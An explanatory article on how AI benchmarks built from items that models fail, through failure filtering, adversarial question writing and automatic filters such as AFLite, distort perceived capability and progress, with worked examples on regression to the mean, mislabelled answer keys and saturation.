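# How benchmarks chosen to expose AI weaknesses skew perceptions of capability

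## What AI benchmarks are and how they come to be chosen

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. A common kind consists of several hundred or several thousand questions with known answers. Testers give every model the same questions and publish the percentage it answers correctly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues of about 110 critical studies, traces the word to land surveying, where a groove in a surface served as the reference point for measuring heights. By the 1960s computer buyers were using benchmark programs to compare machines. According to the short history in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), shared tests became a standard method in speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, with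 sponsorship from the US defence research agency DARPA.

Scores on such tests have influenced opinion and funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how AI methods' poor results on a 1987 DARPA speech test helped cause a long slump in funding, and how a neural network's 2012 win on the image test ImageNet ended it. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk.

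Many of the best-known AI benchmarks consist of tasks that the leading models failed when the benchmark came out, and testers drop these benchmarks once models pass them. A low first score therefore partly reflects the choice of tasks. It is unclear how much that choice distorts what people believe about AI.

### Items, scores, baselines and saturation

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. The simplest score is pass@1, the share of items that a model gets right on a single attempt. Models can give different answers to the same question, so testers often run each item several times and average the results. The company Artificial Analysis tests models independently of their developers. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* prescribes five attempts at each of 40 physics problems in one of its tests, so the pass@1 score is the number of correct attempts divided by 200.

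Strict scoring rules can make a benchmark score much lower. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 grading criteria, or about 13 per task. Its headline score credits an attempt only if the answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a best result of 33.2% in September, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If a model met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time, with its misses independent of one another, it would fully pass only about a third of the tasks (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34). Which figure describes such a model better depends on whether a nearly right answer is useful to the person who asked for it.

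Many builders also give their test to people, whose score is the human baseline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. Some builders recruit members of the public for the baseline and others recruit specialists, so "human level" on one benchmark can be far below "human level" on another.

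A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high and so close together that it no longer distinguishes them. Stanford HAI notes that tests designed to be hard often saturate within a few years.

Saturation explains why builders look for tasks that models fail. An item that every model answers correctly adds the same amount to every score, so it costs money to run without helping to rank the models. Ranking is also what benchmarks do best. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that models rank in largely the same order on different image tests, while their absolute scores do not carry over even between similar datasets. He adds that rankings are less stable for today's language models, where adding a few weak models to a benchmark of many tasks can reorder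 the leaders. Readers outside the field mostly see percentage scores, which, if Hardt is right, can be a poor guide to how much a model can do even when the benchmark ranks models well.

### Which items enter a test

In the most direct form of selection, builders write or collect candidate questions, try them on existing models and throw out the ones that models get right. In the strict version, called failure filtering, a question stays only if one or more named models get it wrong.

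CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, is a documented and fairly mild example of dropping problems that AI models can already solve. Its second edition has 70 problems. Seven frontier models (among the most capable at the time) solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis removed those 30 and uses the other 40, which it calls the hard subset, in its main ranking. A model that solved the easy 30 and half of the rest would score 71% on the full set and 50% on the subset. Anyone can see this effect because the company also reports results for the full set and states its rule for removing problems. Without a record of the removed problems, outsiders would have only the lower score.

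Safety tests go through the same process. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety documentation for one of OpenAI's models, says that the company's earlier tests of forbidden content had become "relatively saturated" and that OpenAI deliberately made the replacements difficult.

### Which tests get built

Benchmark designers have to decide what kind of task is worth testing before they pick individual items. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published advice on this choice in May 2026. Its *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* describes an old formula for benchmarks, made up of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can finish in several hours. Models have caught up with many benchmarks of this type, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The article advises designers of new benchmarks to drop at least one of the old requirements.

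A benchmark builder can add images, for instance. Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%, while limited trials suggested that people could do it in well under half an hour. A builder can also make tasks longer, such as a series of card games in which a player has to learn from one game to the next. Another option is to set work that is hard to mark automatically and have existing human judges assess it, as the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad did with AI solutions in 2025. The last option is to pose problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a computer can check.

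The newsletter sets builders the challenge of "finding places where models still struggle". This is one group's advice, not a count of what builders do. The motive is partly diagnostic, as Epoch AI points out that AI systems fail at some practical jobs and that reasoning tests can help show why. But a builder who follows the advice searches a wide range of possible tasks and picks one that models do badly. The 40% may therefore be accurate for furniture manuals but weak evidence about visual tasks in general, because a puzzle that models solved at once would have made a poor example.

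Builders also need tasks that they can collect easily and mark reliably, which can conflict with the aim of exposing weaknesses. Raji and colleagues describe the tasks in supposedly general benchmarks as "samples of convenience", assembled from whatever the team had to hand rather than from a theory of the ability being tested. Abilities that are inconvenient to test tend to go unmeasured. Stanford HAI reports that tests of robots, of several AI agents working together and of people working with AI remain underdeveloped, and that physical tasks are especially hard to score repeatably. By the time of its report, success on RLBench, a simulated test of robotic manipulation, had reached 89.4%, while robots managed only 12% of real household tasks. Someone who knew only the RLBench result would have greatly overestimated household robots.

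### Which scores people report and quote

Few people read benchmark papers. Most see results in a ranking, a chart in a launch announcement or a figure in the news, where someone has chosen which tests to include.

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one weighted average, its Intelligence Index. In January 2026 it removed MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming), three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported. The best models were then scoring about 90% on MMLU-Pro and 97% on AIME 2025, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. One of the replacements was the original CritPt, on which the best model scored 11.6%. The change of tests lowered the top score on the index from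 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, although no model had got worse.

The replacements continued through the year. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently". It dropped GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, for the same reason in September, and made a larger revision in October.

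| Version of the index | Date | Tests dropped outright since the row above | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | late 2025 | | 73 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | 50 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | IFBench | 60 |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | GPQA Diamond (science), SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), GDPval-AA (office work), τ³-Banking (customer service) | 65 |

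The last score, from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, belongs to Anthropic's leading public model. By then, four of the ten tests in the January index had been replaced by new editions and the other six had been dropped. Anyone who treated the top scores as one continuous series would wrongly conclude that AI was weaker in November 2026 than a year earlier.

Artificial Analysis made these changes partly because of saturation, but it also wanted more realistic tasks and more tests whose contents are private, which developers cannot tune their models to. In September it doubled the weight of private tests to 40%. Some of the difference between old and new scores may therefore come from more accurate testing rather than a preference for tests that models fail.

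Developers choose which benchmark results to publish. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected the published results of four leading models in August 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They found no score for any of the four on the mathematics test MATH-500 or on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions that was once the standard benchmark. The Indian model Sarvam-105B still reported both, scoring 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. On Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test built to be hard for AI, Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7% and Sarvam-105B scored 11.2%. A reader who saw only Claude's 64.7% and Sarvam-105B's 98.6% could think Sarvam-105B was the stronger model.

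Agarwal and Jain warn against taking every missing score as a sign of saturation, since a developer may leave a test out because of cost or because the result is unflattering. They also observe that companies publish the benchmarks that make their own models look good. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in their survey on the programming test SWE-bench Pro, but Anthropic had published no scores for it on three other programming tests, so the model looked absent from a field in which it was strong. Selective reporting remains a problem when companies present finished projects instead of exam scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with impressive projects that the company picked, such as three working electronic devices and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

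### Weaker than it is, or stronger

Benchmark tasks are not a random sample of the work people might want done, and they can make AI look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on which kind of selection matters more. Builders keep tasks that models get wrong and testers retire those that models get right, which can make AI look weaker. Benchmarks also favor short, easily graded tasks and leave out long, messy and physical work, where models do worse, which can make AI look stronger.

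Both can be true because people infer at least three things from a score: how capable a model is, how fast models are improving, and how useful they are in practice.

Of the ways benchmarks are chosen, looking for tasks that AI fails at distorts estimates of ability the most. A 40% score on furniture manuals, for example, doesn't mean that AI can follow two in five diagrams in general, because the benchmark's builder was looking for a weak spot, not a typical task. This leads people to underestimate AI, though the use of convenient formats may offset some of the effect.

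Estimates of how fast AI is improving can be too high or too low. Models have plenty of room to improve on a test where they start with low scores, so a record made up of such tests shows repeated steep rises. Epoch AI mentions a test of handling very long inputs on which earlier models had scored under 40% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos then reached 80%. That jump is real, but the task had been difficult for models, and a test of abilities they already had could not have shown one. Changing the tests in an index has the opposite effect and hides progress, as it did when the score fell from 73 to 50.

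The second reading is strongest when the question is how useful a model is. A near-perfect exam score does not show that a model can complete a job with many steps unsupervised, and Stanford HAI cautions that high scores do not always translate into practical value. A low score can be just as poor a guide, since a benchmark may test a skill that offices rarely need, such as reading analog clocks. Telling the two readings apart requires tasks chosen for reasons unrelated to how models perform on them.

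## How keeping only failed questions changes a score

Failure filtering lowers a model's score without any change in the model. In a hypothetical example, a builder tries 1,000 candidate items on one model, the filter model, and keeps only the items it gets wrong. The model has a 95% chance of answering each of 800 items correctly, a 50% chance on each of another 100, and no chance on the last 100. On average it answers 760 + 50 + 0 = 810 items correctly, so its true score on the pool is 81%.

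The builder runs the model once on every item and keeps the ones it fails. On average, that leaves 40 of the 800 easy items, 50 of the 100 uncertain ones and all 100 of the impossible ones, or 190 in total. The model scores 0% on the new benchmark because the builder has removed every item the model got right. A much stronger or much weaker model would also score 0% on a benchmark built from its own failures.

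Now the builder runs the same model on the 190 items again. The model should get 38 of the 40 easy items and 25 of the 50 uncertain ones right, or 63 out of 190 (33%). Many of the first failures were bad luck, which mostly does not repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Items picked for a bad result tend to give a better one on the next try.

A more careful builder could keep only the items that the model fails twice. About 127 would remain (2 easy, 25 uncertain and 100 impossible), and the model would score about 11% on a third run.

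Real models are inconsistent enough for this to matter. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking work, gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. Each model fully passed between 11 and 19 of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, so a single failure on one of those tasks is weak evidence that the model can't do it.

Models are inconsistent at accounting work too. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu et al., 2026) ran eleven models eight times each on 45 auditing tasks. The best model passed 69% of the tasks on an average attempt but only 44% in all eight. It therefore passed more than 40% of its attempts at the tasks it failed at least once.

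### What other models score on the same items

People usually compare a benchmark's launch score with the scores of later models, which had no part in the filtering. Those models' scores on the 190 items depend on whether they fail the same questions as the filter model.

A second model might also score 81% on the full pool. If its failures are unrelated to the filter model's, the 190 items are effectively a random sample for it, so its expected score on them is still 81%. If it has the same chance as the filter model of answering each item correctly, its expected score is 33%, the same as the filter model's on a retest.

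Actual pairs of models fall between these extremes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how far 15 models fail on the same questions, on a scale where 0 means unrelated failures and 1 means identical ones. The average correlation between two models was 0.38 on MMLU-Pro and 0.46 on a mix of easier tests. For two equally accurate models, the second one's expected score on items that the first one failed is

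accuracy × (1 − correlation).

With an accuracy of 81%, that comes to about 50% at the lower correlation and 43% at the higher one. (In the invented pool, two models with the same chances on every item have a correlation of 0.59, which gives the 33%.)

Leading models may share more errors than the average pair in Chen's data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that accurate models are especially likely to give the same wrong answers, as are models from the same company. In Chen's data, the correlation between models from the same company was 0.53 on the easier tests. At that correlation, an equally able model from the same company would score about 38% on the questions the first model failed. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) also found, in experiments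 with language tests, that filtering against one model made a test harder for the others.

A model can therefore score 0% on a benchmark at launch, and a rival model can score 45% a month later, without any improvement in AI. This first rise shows that existing methods can solve some of the items, but it doesn't show that the rival model is better than the filter model, and it is a bad starting point for estimating the speed of progress. Even the filter model's own score can rise from zero. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the test of that name, attributes the models' first non-zero scores to noise in their answers.

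Rerunning the filter model gives a better baseline than its original 0%, but the baseline is still too low. In the example, the filter model would score 33% on the rerun, while an equally able rival would score 43% to 50%, because the filtering also selected for weaknesses specific to the filter model. It is fairer to compare two models that were not used in the filtering. If one scores 45% and a later one scores 65%, the later model is better at these items.

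The effect is much smaller when a builder uses several filter models and a milder rule. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied two such benchmarks. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve, among other criteria. The builders of MMLU-Pro removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Under such a rule, one model's result decides whether an item stays only when the rest of the panel is right at the threshold. In those cases the item is kept only if the model fails it, so being on the panel can lower the model's score on the kept items but never raise it.

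Li estimated this penalty by applying the rules to stored results with randomly chosen panels. On BigCodeBench, a filter model lost 4.07 points when the panel had 8 members and 0.39 when it had 96. Li also scored the filter models on a version of the tasks that had a different prompt format and was not used in the selection. The loss on that version was about a third as large, so most of the penalty came from the particular answers that had decided the selection.

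Keeping only questions that every model on the panel fails is a far stricter rule, and it leaves questions that are unusually hard for all models. Chen found that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. An equally able new model would probably score well below 43% on a set like that.

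### Wrong answers in the answer key

Models also consistently fail items whose answer keys are wrong. A correct answer is marked wrong however often the builder runs the test, so the item stays in. Suppose 20 of the 100 items the invented model never gets right have wrong keys. They make up 2% of the pool, so a model that answered every item correctly would score 98%. Each round of filtering removes good items but keeps all 20 bad ones.

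| Items kept | Number of items | Filter model's expected score when run again | Share with wrong keys | Score of a model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 81% | 2% | 98% |
| Failed once | 190 | 33% | 11% | 89% |
| Failed twice | 127 | 11% | 16% | 84% |
| Failed three times | 113 | 6% | 18% | 82% |

Giving the model more attempts at each question lets benchmark builders remove questions it failed by bad luck, but it also increases the share of remaining questions with wrong answer keys.

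Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, which people have relabelled twice. According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share was 28% among the photographs that one typical classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Keeping only those 1,892 therefore keeps about a fifth of all the mislabelled photographs, but less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of photographs kept, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4.

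Guo also ranked the photographs by the classifiers' confidence in the official label, which is a common way to find labelling errors. In a group of about the same size with the lowest confidence, 58% of the labels were wrong. The strict failure filter was therefore at least as good at finding labelling errors as a method meant for that purpose, but a benchmark builder who uses the filter keeps the mislabelled photographs as test questions.

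Better filter models can increase the share of wrong labels among the questions kept. CIFAR-10, an easier image test, has wrong labels on only 0.8% of its pictures, and the best classifiers make very few real mistakes on it. One of Guo's strictest filters left 13 pictures, of which 7 had wrong labels. Frontier models now get most questions right on many text benchmarks, so filtering those benchmarks may also leave mostly questions with wrong labels, though Guo's evidence comes from images and questions about images.

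Checking the surviving items by hand seems to help keep out wrong labels. To build ImageNet-A, researchers kept photographs that fooled a classifier, then had people pick out the clear ones. In Guo's sample, about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

Tests of frontier models have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 real software problems, which engineers had already screened for faults. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Often the automatic tests reject working solutions, for example because they require a function name that isn't in the task description. Epoch AI, using a different standard, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of all the tasks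 were invalid.

The audit's percentage corresponds to about 82 flawed tasks. A model that neither guessed nor remembered the hidden requirements could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Someone who assumed the maximum was 100% would have thought progress was slowing with plenty of room left, but a model that didn't guess or remember could gain only about three more points.

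Correcting a benchmark's errors can raise scores. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked and repaired questions and answers from Humanity's Last Exam. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the original question or answer had been wrong.

But wrong answer keys rarely explain all of a low score. Guo tested 36 other models on the ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and their accuracy was 22%. Accuracy was 44% on the 444 photographs for which both relabellings confirmed the original label and found no other labelled object, so the models still failed more than half of the time when the labels were correct.

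### Why scores stay flat and then jump

Filtering also affects how a score changes as models improve, because it tends to leave items of similar difficulty. It removes the easy items, and very difficult ones are scarce even before filtering because someone has to write them and be sure of the answer. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, present a formal model of benchmark builders' incentives. In it, an item distinguishes the leading models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and the cost of writing an item rises increasingly fast with its difficulty. A builder with a limited budget would therefore write items just beyond what current models can do.

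A formula that is common in educational testing shows what follows. It places a model's ability and an item's difficulty on the same scale:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here "score" is the chance of a right answer and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, that chance is 50%. If every question in a benchmark has the same difficulty, the formula also gives the expected score on the whole benchmark.

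Suppose models improve by one unit of ability a year, from three units below the benchmark's average difficulty to three units above it. The table gives their scores on two invented benchmarks. The items in the first are all equally difficult, while those in the second are divided equally among five levels of difficulty, spaced two units apart.

| Ability minus average difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
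|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items equally difficult | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Five levels of difficulty | 21% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 79% |

Although the models improve steadily, their scores on the first benchmark barely change, then jump, then saturate. The same models gain about ten points every year on the second benchmark. The jump comes entirely from the clustering of the items. Real benchmarks are messier than either, because guesses are sometimes right and some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, but a filtered benchmark is likely to be closer to the first row than an unfiltered one is.

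The same improvement in ability can therefore raise a score by different numbers of percentage points. In the first row, the rise from 5% to 12% and the rise from 27% to 50% reflect the same improvement, although the second is more than three times as large in points. A score of 50% also does not mean that a model is halfway to mastering the subject, or twice as capable as one that scores 25%.

Each step on the formula's scale multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7, but treating those steps as equal amounts of ability is a convention. Other S-shaped curves can fit the same scores about as well, and they would keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them. This is also true of scales that combine many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same kind of curve. Whether progress appears to have sped up can therefore depend on the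 choice of curve.

Where the curve is flat near the bottom, large improvements in ability barely change the score, and small changes in the score may be due to chance. *Humanity's Last Exam* warns that small movements near zero in its own results are "not strongly indicative of progress".

A filter can push weaker models' scores down to the level of guessing and change their order. Li looked at the questions from the older test MMLU that were kept in MMLU-Pro. Of the models not used in the filtering, 31 scored below 40% on the full MMLU and between 24% and 27% on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25%. Many pairs of models changed places, far more than in random selections of questions. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, changes of place were no more common than chance would produce. The filtered set was therefore close to useless for comparing weak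 models, but it still worked for stronger ones.

### When a low score is still informative

The failures that survive filtering can be real. In the invented pool, 80 items have correct keys and the model never solves them. They make up 8% of the pool but 63% of the items that the model failed twice, so filtering finds them efficiently. A benchmark of such items, with retests and checked keys, puts a lower limit on what the model cannot do. If the builder also publishes the size of the original pool, readers can work out how common those failures were in it.

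Retests matter because a very low score on one attempt can mean that a model solves the problems only occasionally or that it can't solve them at all, and more attempts help distinguish the two. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports tests of several models on arithmetic in unusual number systems, with 32 attempts at each problem. On three-digit additions in base 7, a small model, R1-1.5B, was right on 8% of single attempts but solved 98% of the problems at least once in 32. It solved none of the base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits, even with 32 attempts at each.

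Whether the 8% or the 98% is the better guide depends on the job. If a program can easily check each answer, a user can let the model keep trying. If nobody will check the answer before acting on it, the single attempt counts, and even a fairly high score may not be enough. Huang and colleagues chose auditing tasks that resemble the work of junior auditors. Because even the best model passed fewer than half of them every time, they concluded that experts still need to review the models' work.

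A low score on an important task is informative no matter how testers found the task. If a model misreads one kind of prescription, a hospital that uses it needs to know, even if testers tried a thousand other kinds before finding that one. But such failures may not be typical of the tasks left out. In the invented example, the model scores 0% on the benchmark's 190 items but would score about 92% on the 810 that the builder discarded.

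## Language-understanding tests from 2017 to 2022

Researchers first described and measured the effects of failure filtering on tests of how well models understand written English. Between 2017 and 2022, models began to score very high on the standard tests, test builders responded by collecting questions that models got wrong, and critics asked what the resulting low scores meant. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones tested then, such as Google's BERT (2018) and Facebook's RoBERTa (2019), so the older models' scores are now useful only as evidence of how selecting questions this way affects a test.

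### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, combined nine language tasks into one average score. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a review is positive. The builders wanted to reward models with general knowledge of language over models made for a single task. At the time they judged that solving GLUE was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", as Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recall in *Dynabench*. (Transfer learning means training a model on one kind of data, such as general text, and then adapting it to a particular task.)

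*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the best average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019. To see how much room was left, Nangia and Bowman gave the tasks to paid non-experts, who averaged 87.1 after brief instructions and 20 examples of each task. By early July, a model had reached 88.4.

GLUE came with a separate set of expert-written sentence pairs for diagnosing weaknesses. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, models scored 0.42 on this set and people scored 0.80, so the models' main GLUE scores did not show that they read English better than people.

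Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced *SuperGLUE*, a harder successor to GLUE. They asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. They rejected many because of licensing, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. They then tried the rest on BERT and on people, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without training. Eight tasks remained, including the two hardest from GLUE.

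Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, describe the same process more bluntly, saying the organizers had to exclude the large majority of submitted tasks because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of paid workers. Samuel Bowman worked on both papers, and it is unclear how many proposals failed for this reason alone. Whatever the number, the organizers were selecting whole tasks by the same rule that others apply to single questions. The launch results, which showed BERT well behind people, covered only the tasks that were kept.

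SuperGLUE's builders expected the last gaps between model and human scores on the two tasks from GLUE to be difficult to close. Within two years, Bowman and Dahl judged all eight SuperGLUE tasks effectively saturated. But *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticizes the benchmark's human scores as unreliable. Where SuperGLUE's builders tested people themselves, they used the majority vote of five workers on only 100 items per task. With so few items, a score in the low 90s has a margin of error of about five points either way.

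### Collecting questions that a model gets wrong

Researchers had two complaints about these tests: they wore out quickly, and models with high scores still failed simple examples. Some builders tried to solve both problems by having people write questions against a live model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement is true, false or undecided given a short passage. They built their dataset, ANLI, in three rounds, each of which worked like this:

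1. A paid writer reads a passage and receives a target label, such as "definitely incorrect".
2. The writer composes a statement that fits the label, and the model classifies it at once.
3. If the model is right, the writer sees how confident it was and tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
4. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third breaks a tie.
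5. Confirmed failures make up the test set. The builders train a stronger model on the rest of the new data and start the next round against it.

BERT was the filter model in the first round, so the procedure guaranteed that it would score 0% on that round's test set. But only 18% of the statements people wrote in that round were confirmed BERT errors, even though every writer was trying to fool it. In the later rounds, against a group of RoBERTa models, the share fell to between 8% and 9%. Those models scored 19% and 20% on the test sets from their own rounds, where guessing gives 33%. The same model can look robust by its error rate and very weak by its test score because the error rate includes the statements it got right and the test score leaves them out.

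The method also magnified differences between models. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same ordinary inference data. On SNLI, an older inference test, BERT scored 91.3% and RoBERTa 92.6%. On the first ANLI test set, they scored 0% and 47.6%. RoBERTa was the better model, but someone who saw only the ANLI scores would have overestimated how much better.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to reading comprehension. Their dataset, AdversarialQA, follows the format of SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A writer asked a question and highlighted the answer in the passage. The researchers kept the question if the model's answer overlapped too little with the highlighted words. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, the oldest of which was BiDAF.

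They then retrained each model ten times on its original data, changing only the random choices made in training, to measure how much of its failure was due to chance. The table gives exact-match scores, which count an answer as correct only if it is identical to the writer's.

| Model the writers tried to beat | Attempts that beat it | Its own score on the test set | Average score after retraining | People's score |
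|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59% | 0% | 12% | 63% |
| BERT | 47% | 0% | 19% | 64% |
| RoBERTa | 44% | 0% | 16% | 59% |

The retrained models had no new data or better design, so the rise in their scores from zero is an early measurement of something close to regression to the mean. Bartolo and colleagues suggested using the retrained scores as the baseline for later models.

Even after the researchers removed questions that none of three checkers could answer, people's answers exactly matched the question writer's only about 60% of the time. On the set built to defeat BiDAF, people scored 63% and BiDAF scored 0%. RoBERTa, a newer model trained only on ordinary SQuAD questions, scored 49%, closing most of that gap.

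Kiela and colleagues turned the method into a public website, Dynabench, with tasks in inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. They reported confirmed error rates of 33% to 44% and concluded that language processing was "far from solved". But people wrote the text to cause errors, so these rates do not show how often the models failed on ordinary text. The 33% for inference is also hard to reconcile with the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues reported over ANLI's three rounds, which supplied nearly all of the inference examples counted. The 33% may cover only the newest round.

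Kiela and colleagues argued for this way of testing on the grounds that a model's worst case matters more than its average one when people put it into a critical system. They conceded that the method can produce unnatural text and is not guaranteed to suit future models. They recommended scoring models on every past round and on good ordinary tests.

### Filtering questions automatically

Writers are expensive, but a benchmark builder with a large dataset can use an algorithm instead. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a test of common-sense reasoning and the best-known of these algorithms, AFLite, which was designed to remove giveaways. SNLI, for example, asks a model whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) found that a RoBERTa model that saw only the second sentence still chose the right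 label 72% of the time, against about 33% for guessing, because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues in their wording.

AFLite works in four steps:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset and set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining items at random many times. For each split, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
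3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, then repeat the process on the rest until few predictable items remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

AFLite removes predictable items, whether their wording gives the answer away or they are simply easy. On SNLI, filtering lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. Filtering also left less training data, but removing the same amount at random lowered accuracy by only about four points. People's accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed some items just for being easy.

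RoBERTa was 4.5 points ahead of people on the full test and 15 points behind them on the filtered one. The full test probably overstated the model's ability. Bowman and Dahl point out that when annotators disagree, a model can learn which label they usually choose and so outscore any one of them without understanding the sentences better. The filtered test, however, lowered the model's score by leaving out easy items it was good at.

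In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues tested how much the outcome depends on the filter model. They ran AFLite with 18 different models on two inference tests, SNLI and MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They adapted the algorithm so that its classifiers learned only from separate training questions, then scored all 18 models on every filtered test.

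Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After the test was filtered with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Filtering lowered scores less on the common-sense tests, which were harder to begin with.

The models' rankings also became unstable. On the inference tests, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% under the strongest filters, so a few questions could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues note that some of this is expected because models guess more when only hard questions are left. But a model's rank never improved when it was also the filter, and usually fell by several places, which chance does not explain. They found signs of the same penalty in the hand-written datasets. In ANLI's second and third rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa, the filter model, scored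 markedly worse.

Stronger filter models left a larger share of questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each question in the two inference tests, and only three had to agree for an answer to become official. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Wrong labels are probably part of the explanation, given Guo's later work on photographs. A model that gave a reasonable minority answer to a disputed question was marked wrong.

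Bowman and Dahl argued that collecting the questions a model gets wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, and that it rewards later models for being different from this filter model instead of better. A new model can take first place while making as many mistakes as the filter model, because the test leaves out questions the filter model answered correctly, including those the new model would get wrong. A developer could do this deliberately by avoiding the filter model's training text. Filtering can also remove every question about a skill the filter model has mastered, so the benchmark no longer tests whether later models have that skill.

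In "What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" (2021), Samuel Bowman and George Dahl preferred ordinary tests that are larger, harder and more carefully labelled. By their estimate, a test of a few thousand questions can usually detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many. The need for such large tests shows why builders instead look for questions that current models get wrong.

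### Real weaknesses and useful training data

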